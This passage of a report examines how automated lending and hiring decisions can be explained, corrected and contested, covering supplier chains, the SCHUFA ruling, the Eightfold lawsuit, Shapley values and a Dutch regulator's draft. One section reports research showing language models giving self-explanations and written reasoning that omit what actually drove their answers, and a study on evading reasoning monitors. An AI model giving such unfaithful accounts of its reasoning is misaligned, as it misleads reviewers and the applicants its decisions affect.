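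*C₃^(d−1) · e + C₄ · (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))*

*C₃* depends on how strongly each model reacts to its inputs and how imprecise each company's estimate is. If *C₃* is 2, going from two companies to five raises the multiplier on *e* from 2 to 16. Hopkins and colleagues show that the limit is tight, so the error can grow exponentially, but only if *C₃* is greater than 1. If the models react weakly and the estimates are precise, the error stays bounded however long the chain is.

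They also simulated chains of small neural networks trained on artificial data with 12 inputs. In each of 50 trials, they compared the combined explanations for 100 cases with explanations computed with access to the whole chain. The two agreed less as the chain grew longer and as each company used more suppliers. Someone who followed the combined explanation to get a better result would consistently have had to change more about herself. The restaurant manager, for example, might spend a year on a qualification that hardly affected her rating.

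The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is in hiring or lending. Hopkins and colleagues say that even untrained networks would have worked, because the study measured explanations rather than the quality of predictions. They also assume that a company cannot afford to send hundreds or thousands of altered cases through its suppliers' models. A company that could do so would not need the suppliers' explanations, so in some supply chains the obstacle may be cost.

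A supplier's design choices can also limit what its customers can fix. In another experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers by adapting base models that had been trained to meet a fairness requirement. The stricter the original requirement, the more accuracy the adapted model had to give up to be fair, even if its developer used another definition of fairness. The researchers adapted only the last layer of each model, and more extensive retraining might reduce this loss. Still, a vendor could face the trade-off without knowing that its supplier had caused it.

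### What model makers disclose

The vendor in the hotel case could at least look up what the maker of its language model has published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 makers of foundation models, large pre-trained models that other companies build on, on 100 indicators. Some of the indicators cover whether a company names its five main sources for each way it acquires training data.

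The average score on the index was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The seven companies that submitted their own reports scored considerably higher than the other six, for which the researchers collected the information, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into answering.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since then is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added new companies in 2025. But some disclosure did get worse. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, no longer discloses the computing power and energy it uses for training, though it did a year earlier.

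The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, which is mildly encouraging for a vendor choosing a supplier. A large customer might learn more under a confidentiality agreement than the public does. But even a company with a perfect score would not have explained how its model processed this applicant's CV.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A person who wants an explanation has to know which company owes it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit agency that calculates a score makes an automated decision, or whether only the lender does.

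SCHUFA supplies German businesses with information about consumers' creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said its business partners made the actual decisions.

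OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that she might get no explanation from anyone. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the lender could not explain that logic because it lacked the information.

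The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice for a ruling, which came on 7 December 2023. The judges went through the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR in turn:

1. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
2. SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically.
3. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank almost always refused a loan if the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant.
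4. The calculation is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The Court of Justice added that any narrower reading would leave the gap that the Wiesbaden court had described. As a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) notes, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how banks use the scores and did not examine the practice itself, so an agency could still try to show that a particular lender often approves people with low scores.

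The ruling makes SCHUFA responsible for the explanation, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* later settled roughly how detailed such an explanation must be. The SCHUFA ruling also means that the company may calculate these scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision covered the use of scores, not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but drew on the GDPR's preamble to hold that any national law authorising such decisions must give people at least the rights in Article 22(3), including the right to human intervention.

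OQ could therefore ask for a person at SCHUFA to review her score. That person could correct it, but a loan officer would still have to approve the loan. Since the loan officer could not correct the score, she may need a review at SCHUFA first and then another at the lender. The Court did not say that the lender must reopen its decision after SCHUFA changes the score.

The law is less clear when a lender combines several scores. Suppose it buys scores from three agencies, averages them, and refuses anyone below 50. An applicant who gets 48 from all three is refused. Each agency can argue that its score did not decide the outcome, because without it the average would still be 48. If the courts accepted this, only the lender would have made an automated decision, and it would again be unable to explain the scores. A court could avoid this result by asking how strongly the lender relied on the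 scores as a group, but the SCHUFA judgment concerned a single score.

An agency may not know whether it is making automated decisions. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. If an agency sells the same score to 500 lenders, and some refuse everyone below a threshold while others hardly look at it, the agency would be making automated decisions for the first group but not the second. It would have to ask the lenders how they use the score, or assume that Article 22 always applies.

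### Correcting what someone else recorded

For the restaurant manager, getting the mistake corrected may matter more than an explanation. If EU law applies, she can ask each company for the personal data it holds about her and any available information about where the data came from. She can also ask who received the data, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people are normally entitled to the recipients' names. In principle, she can trace the record from the hotel back to the broker, though each company normally has a month to answer. If one of them kept no note of its source, she can't trace the record any further.

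Once she reaches the broker, she can require it to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. The broker must then tell everyone who received the data from it about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The scoring company would then learn that she had not left three jobs in a year. The GDPR does not expressly require the company to recalculate her score, but companies must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, so a score based on a record the company knows to be false is hard to defend. She can also require a company to restrict its use of data she disputes while it checks their accuracy.

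An inferred trait is harder to correct than a date. European regulators say that the right to correction covers scores and profiles as well as the data behind them, but no document proves that a person is committed to her work. She could add a statement to her file, but that would achieve little if only software reads the file. She has a better chance of getting the inference removed if she can find a factual error in the data behind it.

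In the United States, the main law on bought information about people is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. It applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply credit and other reports to others, including reports used for hiring. An employer must tell an applicant that it may obtain a report on her, and must get her written permission first. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a description of her rights. If she disputes an entry, the company that supplied the report normally has 30 days to investigate free of charge, and it must correct or delete anything that is wrong or it cannot verify.

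These rights work well against the broker's mistake. She would get the copy before the rejection, so she would not have to discover that a broker was involved, and the agency cannot keep an entry just because she cannot disprove it. But the Act does not say how long the employer must wait after sending the copy, and the hotel may fill the job during the investigation.

The FCRA gives people weaker rights over scores. The general right to see one's file excludes risk scores and other predictors, although separate rules cover credit scores. After a rejection, the employer must state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it, which is nearly the opposite of the SCHUFA ruling.

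### The suit against Eightfold

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, which provides hiring software to employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. Their complaint, Towards Justice's *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, invokes the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and two California laws. The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge* reports that Kistler has almost 20 years of experience in product management and got no interviews for the senior PayPal jobs she applied for through the platform.

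The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gives applicants a score from 0 to 5 for their "likelihood of success" and that employers often discard low scorers before a person looks at them. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says the software allegedly also applies labels such as "team player" and "introvert". The plaintiffs need to prove only that Eightfold sold consumer reports without following the rules for such reports, not that the software is biased.

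According to the complaint, Eightfold collects social media posts, location data and internet activity. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that a spokesperson denied this to Reuters and said the company uses only information that candidates provide or employers share. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, indicated that hiring scores were probably consumer reports, but it later withdrew the guidance.

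The dispute over data affects the legal question. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) expects the court to consider whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information in order to supply consumer reports to others. If Eightfold only analyses what an employer sends it, it can more easily present itself as a software provider. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026), the company has also argued that the FCRA was written for a "materially different industry".

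In March, Eightfold moved the case to a federal court in San Francisco. AI CERTs, a training company's website, listed an April deadline for a motion to dismiss and a first case conference in June. On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the suit as a test of whether the FCRA covers such scores.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see the reports about them and dispute the contents. A wrong job date would be easy to resolve, but a label such as "introvert" would be much harder because it is unclear what could verify it. On a strict reading of the law, Eightfold might have to delete any trait it could not verify, which would give it a strong reason to stop inferring them. Eightfold could answer that a prediction is an opinion and cannot be inaccurate in the way a job date can.

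Even if Eightfold wins, suppliers of hiring software could still be liable under discrimination law. In a separate case, a federal judge allowed claims against Workday, another supplier, to go ahead on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, a legal commentary, describes a growing mismatch between courts, which are expanding suppliers' responsibility, and contracts, which shift the risk to customers.

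### What suppliers must document, and what a contract can add

The EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to prepare technical documentation on the system's design, the origin and main characteristics of its training data, the tests, and later changes. This documentation is for the authorities. The hotel would receive instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, how to interpret its output. Companies that supply components to the vendor must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs, although the Act exempts most free and open-source components. These duties are among those postponed to December 2027.

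Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on a model documentation of its abilities and limits and of the type and origin of its training data. They must also publish a summary of the training content. They can still protect trade secrets. Makers of some open-source models do not have to provide the documentation, but they must still publish the summary.

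A customer can also legally become the supplier. If a bank uses a general-purpose AI system to assess creditworthiness, a high-risk purpose that the original supplier did not intend, the bank takes on the supplier's duties and must document a system whose training it never saw. The original supplier must help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use, and a sentence in its terms is enough to do that.

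All these documents describe a system in general, so they would not show that the broker had confused two people. The hotel's contract with the vendor could make such an error easier to find. It could require every rating to come with its date, the model's version, the main factors and the source of any bought record. It could also require the vendor to keep old versions of the model available for as long as applicants can complain, to answer a reviewer's questions within five working days, and to recalculate a rating after a correction. The vendor would need similar promises from its own suppliers.

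Whether the hotel gets these terms depends on its size. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers of AI services generally use standard contracts, at least for smaller clients, and that a customer usually depends on its provider far more than the provider depends on it. A chain with a thousand hotels might get the terms when a single hotel would not. Trade associations could help by drafting common terms for their members.

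### Can a customer test what it cannot trace?

Suppliers can reply that customers don't need this history. People check a thermometer against known temperatures without asking how the factory made it. Similarly, the hotel could run past applications through the software, compare the ratings with how well the hired managers performed, and change one fact at a time to see which ones affect the rating. The hotel would probably learn more about the software's behaviour from a week of such tests than from a complete list of the training texts.

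This is a good way for the hotel to decide whether to buy the software, provided it repeats the tests after updates. It is less useful for answering the restaurant manager. If the reviewer could switch off the reliability score, she would learn that the rating depended on it. But no test of the software would reveal the confusion with the namesake, because the software handled the false record exactly as its makers intended. The reviewer can find that error only by tracing the input or asking the applicant about it.

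Researchers could measure how often tracing works by taking several hundred real rejections, with the applicants' consent, and asking one company after another where each input came from. They would record where the trail ended and how often correcting an error changed the decision. If most trails ended at a company that refused to answer, stronger disclosure duties would help. If most ended at companies that had kept no record, disclosure would come too late, and the law would have to require suppliers to attach the source to the data when they sell it.

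## Can an explanation be checked by the person who receives it?

The person who receives an explanation can check only part of it. An applicant refused by a bank can check the facts about himself that the explanation mentions, such as his income. He usually can't check whether it describes what the model did, because that takes access to the model. The bank's reviewer may have that access, but every explanation starts from the recorded inputs, so she can learn exactly how a false credit score led to a refusal and still not notice that the score is false.

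### Two accounts of the refusal at 0.31

The bar chart on the reviewer's screen probably shows Shapley values, the best-known kind of feature attribution. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the idea to machine learning by treating a model's inputs as the players. Lundberg and Lee's software, SHAP, is now a standard tool.

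The calculation starts with an imaginary applicant whose inputs are all average and changes them one at a time to the real applicant's values. Each change moves the risk by an amount that can depend on which inputs have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. In a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

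The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v(S)* is the model's result when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have average values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *i* does.

Suppose the bank's model gives these results:

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Risk of default |
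|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Credit score only | 0.18 |
| Stability only | 0.14 |
| Credit score and stability | 0.31 |

The applicant's income is average, so its share is zero. If the credit score changes before stability, it raises the risk by 0.08, from 0.10 to 0.18. If it changes after stability, it raises the risk by 0.17, from 0.14 to 0.31. The credit score's share is the average of the two, 0.125. Stability adds 0.04 if it changes first and 0.13 if it changes second, so its share is 0.085. The shares add up to 0.21, the full difference between the applicant's risk and the average applicant's.

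A counterfactual explanation shows which changes to the inputs would have reversed the refusal. With an average credit score and everything else unchanged, the applicant's risk would have been 0.14. With an average stability number instead, it would have been 0.18. Both are below the cut-off of 0.25, so either change alone would have got him the loan.

The chart correctly divides up the gap between him and the average applicant, and the counterfactuals correctly identify changes that would have been enough for approval. Someone who saw only the chart might think the stability number was a minor factor, although the bank would have approved the loan without it.

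Readers can also easily misread the chart by subtracting a bar from the total. Subtracting the stability bar, 0.085, from 0.31 leaves 0.225, but the model gives 0.18 when stability is average. The results differ because the two inputs reinforce each other. Separately they add 0.08 and 0.04, but together they add 0.21, and the method splits the extra 0.09 equally between them. If the bank's cut-off had been 0.20, the subtraction would have wrongly suggested that correcting the stability number could not help.

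Now suppose the credit agency recorded another man's missed payment under the applicant's name, and his score should have been average. His risk was really 0.14, and the bank should have lent him the money. The chart would still show 0.125 and 0.085, and the counterfactuals would be the same as before, because the software calculates them from the recorded values. The reviewer can see from the explanation that an error in the credit score would change the outcome, so she has a good reason to call the agency. But she can only find out whether there is an error from the agency's records or from the applicant, and she may have nobody to ask about the stability number.

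### Correct explanations can disagree

The shares depend on whom the software compares the applicant with. Suppose freelancers have average incomes and credit scores, but their stability numbers are typically as low as his. The average freelancer's risk is then 0.14. Measured from there, his credit score accounts for the whole rise to 0.31 and stability for none of it. A bank could defend either comparison, but if it showed him only the one with freelancers, he would have no reason to ask about the stability number.

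Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. LIME, the tool from the previous section, fits a straight line to small changes around one case, so it doesn't measure the distance from an average applicant. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four data sets, including one on COMPAS scores and one on German loans. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the same prediction, and sometimes about whether an input raised or lowered it. Many of the data scientists the researchers asked dealt with such conflicts by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best, and a loan officer is unlikely to do better.

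An explanation also covers only the model that the bank built. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers from which it starts, and another run might have produced an equally accurate model that approved the loan. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) measured how often models of similar accuracy give different predictions in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. On data about reoffending, they found a model that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equally accurate models was used. Even from a perfectly faithful explanation of the bank's model, the applicant could not learn that his result depended on such a choice.

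### What an absurd explanation proves

An applicant might look for something in the explanation that makes no sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* gives an example from a set of 1,000 German credit records. A model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME's explanation also showed that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

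If two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer, the model got one of them wrong, but the mistake may have been the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal. The paper proves this with a counterexample that works roughly as follows. A lender wants to approve anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, but its model gives everyone below that level double their true chance. It scores an applicant with a 20 per cent chance at 40 per cent and correctly refuses the loan, but scores one with a 26 per cent chance at 52 per cent and wrongly approves it. The refused applicant could point to the near-identical applicant who got a loan, but the refusal would still be correct.

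The paper proves similar results for LIME and for "anchors", rules that state conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision. In each case, a conflict between the explanation and common sense shows that the model makes a mistake on some case similar to the applicant's, and most models make mistakes somewhere. Common sense can also be wrong. A lender may treat otherwise similar applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

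The example is weak evidence of how often real lenders produce such absurdities. The researchers deliberately let the model, a decision tree, overfit its training data. It classified 68 per cent of applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70 per cent. The logical point does not depend on the model's quality, and it fits the low bar for starting a review described in the first section. A lender that sees such an explanation should have someone look at the case, but the explanation alone doesn't justify reversing the decision.

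### When the company writes its own explanation

So far the bank has been honest, but a company might not be. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a reason he cannot admit and gives a plausible one instead. The customer has no way to tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

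Le Merrer and Trédan prove that someone who can only send requests to a company cannot verify an explanation by itself, because whatever the company's real grounds, some acceptable explanation fits that one decision equally well. Customers could compare several explanations and look for contradictions, but the researchers found that the probability of catching a dishonest company this way is low in practical settings.

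Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that people mostly ask for explanations when their interests conflict with those of the company providing them. Several explanations of the same decision are usually defensible, as the comparison with freelancers illustrated, and there is no agreed standard for choosing the right one. The company can therefore choose the explanation that suits it without stating anything false. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the transparency that the law is meant to achieve.

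Neither result shows that companies often mislead people. A lender that invents reasons risks a fine, and may be found out if it is careless. CK, the Austrian phone customer, could see that something was wrong because the credit agency's explanation contradicted the refusal. A consistent explanation would not have alerted her, so the Vienna court's expert had good reason to ask for comparable cases as well.

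These results are less serious for a reviewer at the bank than for the applicant, because the reviewer can ask a colleague to run the model again. But when the explanation comes from the credit agency, she is in the same position as the applicant. An authority or court expert with access to the agency's model could check the explanation for both of them, but could also test the model directly and would hardly need the explanation.

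### Asking the language model

The reviewer could ask the language model why it gave the applicant a stability score of 0.4. The answer might be that his salary arrives irregularly and that he often sends money to a private individual. The model generates this answer as it does any other text, by calculating which words are likely to come next, so the answer may not match the calculation that produced 0.4. Because it sounds like a loan officer's explanation, the reviewer could easily mistake it for the same kind of evidence.

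*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a case in which a model's explanation did not match its calculation. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the calculations inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method that schools teach.

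Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, even though it looks more trustworthy than an account produced afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

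Tests on decisions about people have found the same thing. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups of different race or gender, and there was no sign of this in the models' written reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, changing one characteristic at a time and checking whether it appeared in the reasoning as a reason. Characteristics such as fluency in Spanish or the formality of an applicant's writing affected some models' decisions without being given as reasons. This kind of influence is a concern for a bank that lets a language model read transaction descriptions.

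Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models have trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is hard enough to require written steps. Rating someone's stability does not require them, because a model can produce a number immediately.

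The reviewer can still use the reply to choose which transactions an engineer should change in a test run, but the evidence is then the stability number from that run, not the reply.

### The Dutch authority's draft

The Dutch data protection authority has drafted guidance on explaining decisions that fall under Article 22. The public consultation period was 21 April to 26 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority's inquiry into right to explanation in automated decision making*, 2026).

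The Dutch DPA's draft guidelines require a general explanation, normally before the decision, and a specific one when someone asks. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the specific explanation must include the personal data used as factors, their weight in this decision, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data relate to the outcome. The man refused at 0.31 would therefore learn that the bank had given him a stability number. The purpose is to let people check that the data are accurate and lawfully used, and to help them ask for human review or challenge the decision.

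PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the scale on which the authority places algorithms, from "insightful" to opaque:

| Place on the scale | Examples | How far an organisation can explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Insightful | A few rules, a small regression model, a small decision tree | People can follow the steps from input to result |
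| Possible to make more transparent | Many rules, a regression with many variables, a large decision tree, some neural networks | Feature attribution or counterfactuals help but may need additional information |
| Opaque | Systems, often with many inputs, whose results do not change in proportion to the inputs or in a consistent direction | No current technique appears to be sufficient |

The draft's example of an insightful model predicts house prices in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. Anyone can calculate that a house of 50 square metres should cost €350,000, and that ten more square metres would add €50,000. The bank's risk model is harder to follow because its inputs reinforce each other, though it has only three. The language model that produces the stability number is at the opaque end of the scale. A bank that classified only its risk model would rate the whole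 decision as more readable than it is.

The authority is sceptical even about the middle of the scale, citing an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person concerned to check it. For opaque models, it sees no technique yet that sufficiently explains an automated decision. Before using such a model, an organisation must therefore work out whether it will be able to meet its duty to explain.

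Taken literally, the draft comes close to Rudin's conclusion that organisations should not use unreadable models for important decisions. If no technique is sufficient, a bank that honestly asked itself the question would have to answer no. But neither summary reports an outright ban, and the draft would not apply where a loan officer was meaningfully involved. The draft is somewhat stricter than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the Court of Justice suggested that something close to a counterfactual might be enough.

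In the draft, a language model's account of itself does not count as an explanation. In the draft's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not describe how the model found it. Nobody can check the stability number, 0.4, by multiplication, so the model's reply would not even give a reason to believe it.

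The authority follows the Court of Justice on secrecy. A genuine trade secret or a concrete, demonstrable risk that people will game the system can limit an explanation but cannot justify giving none. A general concern about economic interests is not enough. The organisation must still explain as much as it can, for instance by describing what the algorithm does without disclosing it. It must also tell the person that the explanation is limited and why, and mention the right to complain to the authority and to go to court. The person then knows that something is missing but still can't judge whether the omission matters.

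Much of the draft concerns presentation. It recommends a short overview that people can open for more detail, and warns against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too unclear. As an example of what to avoid, it quotes a refusal that refers to a high score on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version explains that the requested loan amount had the most influence, which is easier for people to understand but no easier for them to verify.

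The draft's most persuasive evidence that reasons can be enough is a case from Finland. A lender automatically refused a man's loan application. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if Swedish had been his mother tongue. He did not need to see the formula, because the lender had admitted to using grounds he could challenge immediately. But this depended on the lender being willing to tell him.

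The authority held a workshop on the draft in May at the CPDP data protection conference. The programme, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, listed publication as due later in the year, but no final version appears to have come out by early October 2026. The authority may soften its position on opaque models after the consultation, since lenders and software companies had reason to object to it.

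### What people could get instead

Two papers from 2026 accept that standard explanations are poor for challenging a decision and look for better tools. Both broadly favor giving people more ways to test the decision themselves, but one would also give them evidence from other models, and the other expert help.

Two papers propose starting with the data. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* proposes that people see the values the organisation used about them, including those it collected elsewhere. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too much debt for her income. The record might be out of date or contain a clerical error. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio, but Aisha would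 notice it at once if the bank asked her to confirm her record.

This is probably the cheapest improvement. It would have revealed the other man's missed payment if the credit agency had shown the applicant its payment records as well as his score. He couldn't confirm a stability of 0.4, but he could at least ask why the bank uses that measure.

Both papers also propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. In the first, this is mainly so that people can find out whether correcting a value would change the decision. The second focuses more on discrimination and discusses Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who brought a discrimination case after employers' personality tests kept him out of low-skilled service jobs. He needed to be told that a better test result would have got him an interview. An employer could instead have truthfully told him that he needed more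 work experience, which would have given him no reason to complain.

Software designed to give useful advice tends to produce explanations of the second kind, because it concentrates on things people can change. Nobody can act on advice to be a woman or a native speaker of Swedish, so such software might never have shown the Finnish applicant what he learned. People who can choose their own questions do not depend on which explanations the company selects.

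It may take many questions to rule out discrimination. A candidate might still have been refused an interview if only her race or only her sex had been different, even though the employer would have interviewed a white man with the same CV. Three such characteristics, each with two possible values, give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. But a company has to limit the questions, because the answers could reveal the model itself and private information about other people.

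People who can ask only a few questions need to know which ones to ask. The second paper gives the hypothetical example of Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue, apparently because vegan diets tend to contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He would have to know about diet, anaemia and his own disease to use the explanation. The paper therefore proposes caseworkers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge to help people choose their questions. It notes that this would be expensive and leaves open how much cost is reasonable.

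Le Merrer and Trédan's result also implies that if the bank runs the service that answers the applicant's questions, he has to trust that it uses the model that refused him. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed could provide some assurance, as could a copy of the model held by a regulator. Without one of these, the applicant still has to rely on an interested party for all ten answers, as he did for the original explanation.

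Only the first paper proposes telling people how much the decisions of equally good models differ in their case. The lender would train multiple models on the same data by the same procedure, varying the arbitrary choices, and report how many would have approved the application. If 70 out of 100 models refused the applicant and 30 approved him, the lender should admit at least a 30 per cent chance that a model picked at random from the 100 is wrong about him. The smaller group sets the minimum because the 30 are wrong if the data justify a refusal, and the 70 are wrong if the data justify an approval.

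This number would have been useful to the people in Marx, Calmon and Ustun's study whose predictions depended on the choice of model. A reviewer who saw it would know that the case was close and that she should look for other evidence. It would not be a reason to reverse the decision, because most of the models still produced the same result. Agreement among the models would also be less reassuring than it looked, because the calculation assumes that the inputs are correct. If all 100 models received the same false credit score, they might well all produce a refusal.

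The first paper proposes letting people submit facts that the model never considered. A student flagged by cheating-detection software could produce earlier drafts, and the freelancer could show a contract for a permanent job. The paper proves that more information does not increase errors on average if the lender uses it optimally. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the contract, so the freelancer would have to persuade the reviewer that it lowers his risk enough to approve the loan. The reviewer could decide this without an explanation of the model, as advocates of a fresh decision recommend.

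The paper argues that EU law may already entitle people to all of this. Article 22 lets them express their point of view, which could include new evidence, and the GDPR's preamble calls on organisations to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. People's right to see their own data is well established. The argument is weaker for queries and for disagreement between models, because a court would have to read the right to an explanation broadly enough to make a bank train and maintain dozens of models it did not otherwise need. Queries could also reveal business secrets. The paper acknowledges both problems.

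### What would settle it

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a person cannot verify a single explanation from outside. It is still unknown how often explanations are wrong in practice, but a regulator could find out by keeping copies of several lenders' models and recalculating the explanations those lenders send out. Customers would have less need to check for themselves if nearly all the explanations were accurate, while the regulator would have a strong reason to make such inspections routine if many were not.

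The same lenders could compare the alternatives by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive a standard explanation, a copy of their full record, or the record with ten queries and a caseworker. The main measure would be how many wrong decisions each group got corrected, and at what cost. If the record alone did nearly as well as the record with queries and a caseworker, lenders could offer it to everyone immediately.

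## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes, but they miss many and sometimes reverse correct decisions. They seem to do best when they have information the machine lacked. Nearly all the evidence concerns staff who see a recommendation before a decision takes effect, so it is a weaker guide to how well reviewers handle complaints.

### Correcting mistakes and making new ones

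Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 applicants, and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer looks at all 1,000, catches 40 per cent of the wrong refusals and reverses 5 per cent of the right ones.

| | 50 wrong refusals | 950 right refusals |
|---|---|---|
| She reverses | 20 | about 48 |
| She confirms | 30 | about 902 |

The reviewer has corrected 20 mistakes and made about 48 new ones, so the bank ends up with about 78 wrong decisions instead of 50. She does better than guessing, since she is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. But right refusals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she has many more chances to make a mistake than to correct one.

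Let *p* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong refusals she catches, and *r* the share of right refusals she reverses. Her review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

*c / r > (1 − p) / p*

When 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, there are 19 right refusals for every wrong one. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the wrong refusals will therefore introduce more errors than they correct if they also reverse more than about 2 per cent of the right ones.

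The reviewer corrects more mistakes for each one she makes if she sees only people who complain and they tend to have good grounds. Suppose 100 people complain and the bank wrongly refused 30 of them. The same reviewer would correct 12 of those mistakes and make three or four new ones.

This count treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a default costs the bank three times what a repaid loan earns, the 48 mistaken approvals cost it as much as about 143 wrongful refusals. A benefits agency might reasonably consider wrongful refusals worse, because wrongly leaving a disabled person without an income can be much worse than paying someone who does not qualify. If each wrongful refusal counted for more than about 2.4 wrongful payments, the review would be worth having after all.

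An experiment can show whether reviewers help only if it measures both how often they reject the machine's wrong advice and how often they reject its good advice. Many researchers report only how often people agree with the machine. That isn't enough, because a reviewer who always agrees catches no mistakes, while frequent disagreement may only mean that the reviewer is rejecting good advice.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

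In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in lending and hiring. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment in 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

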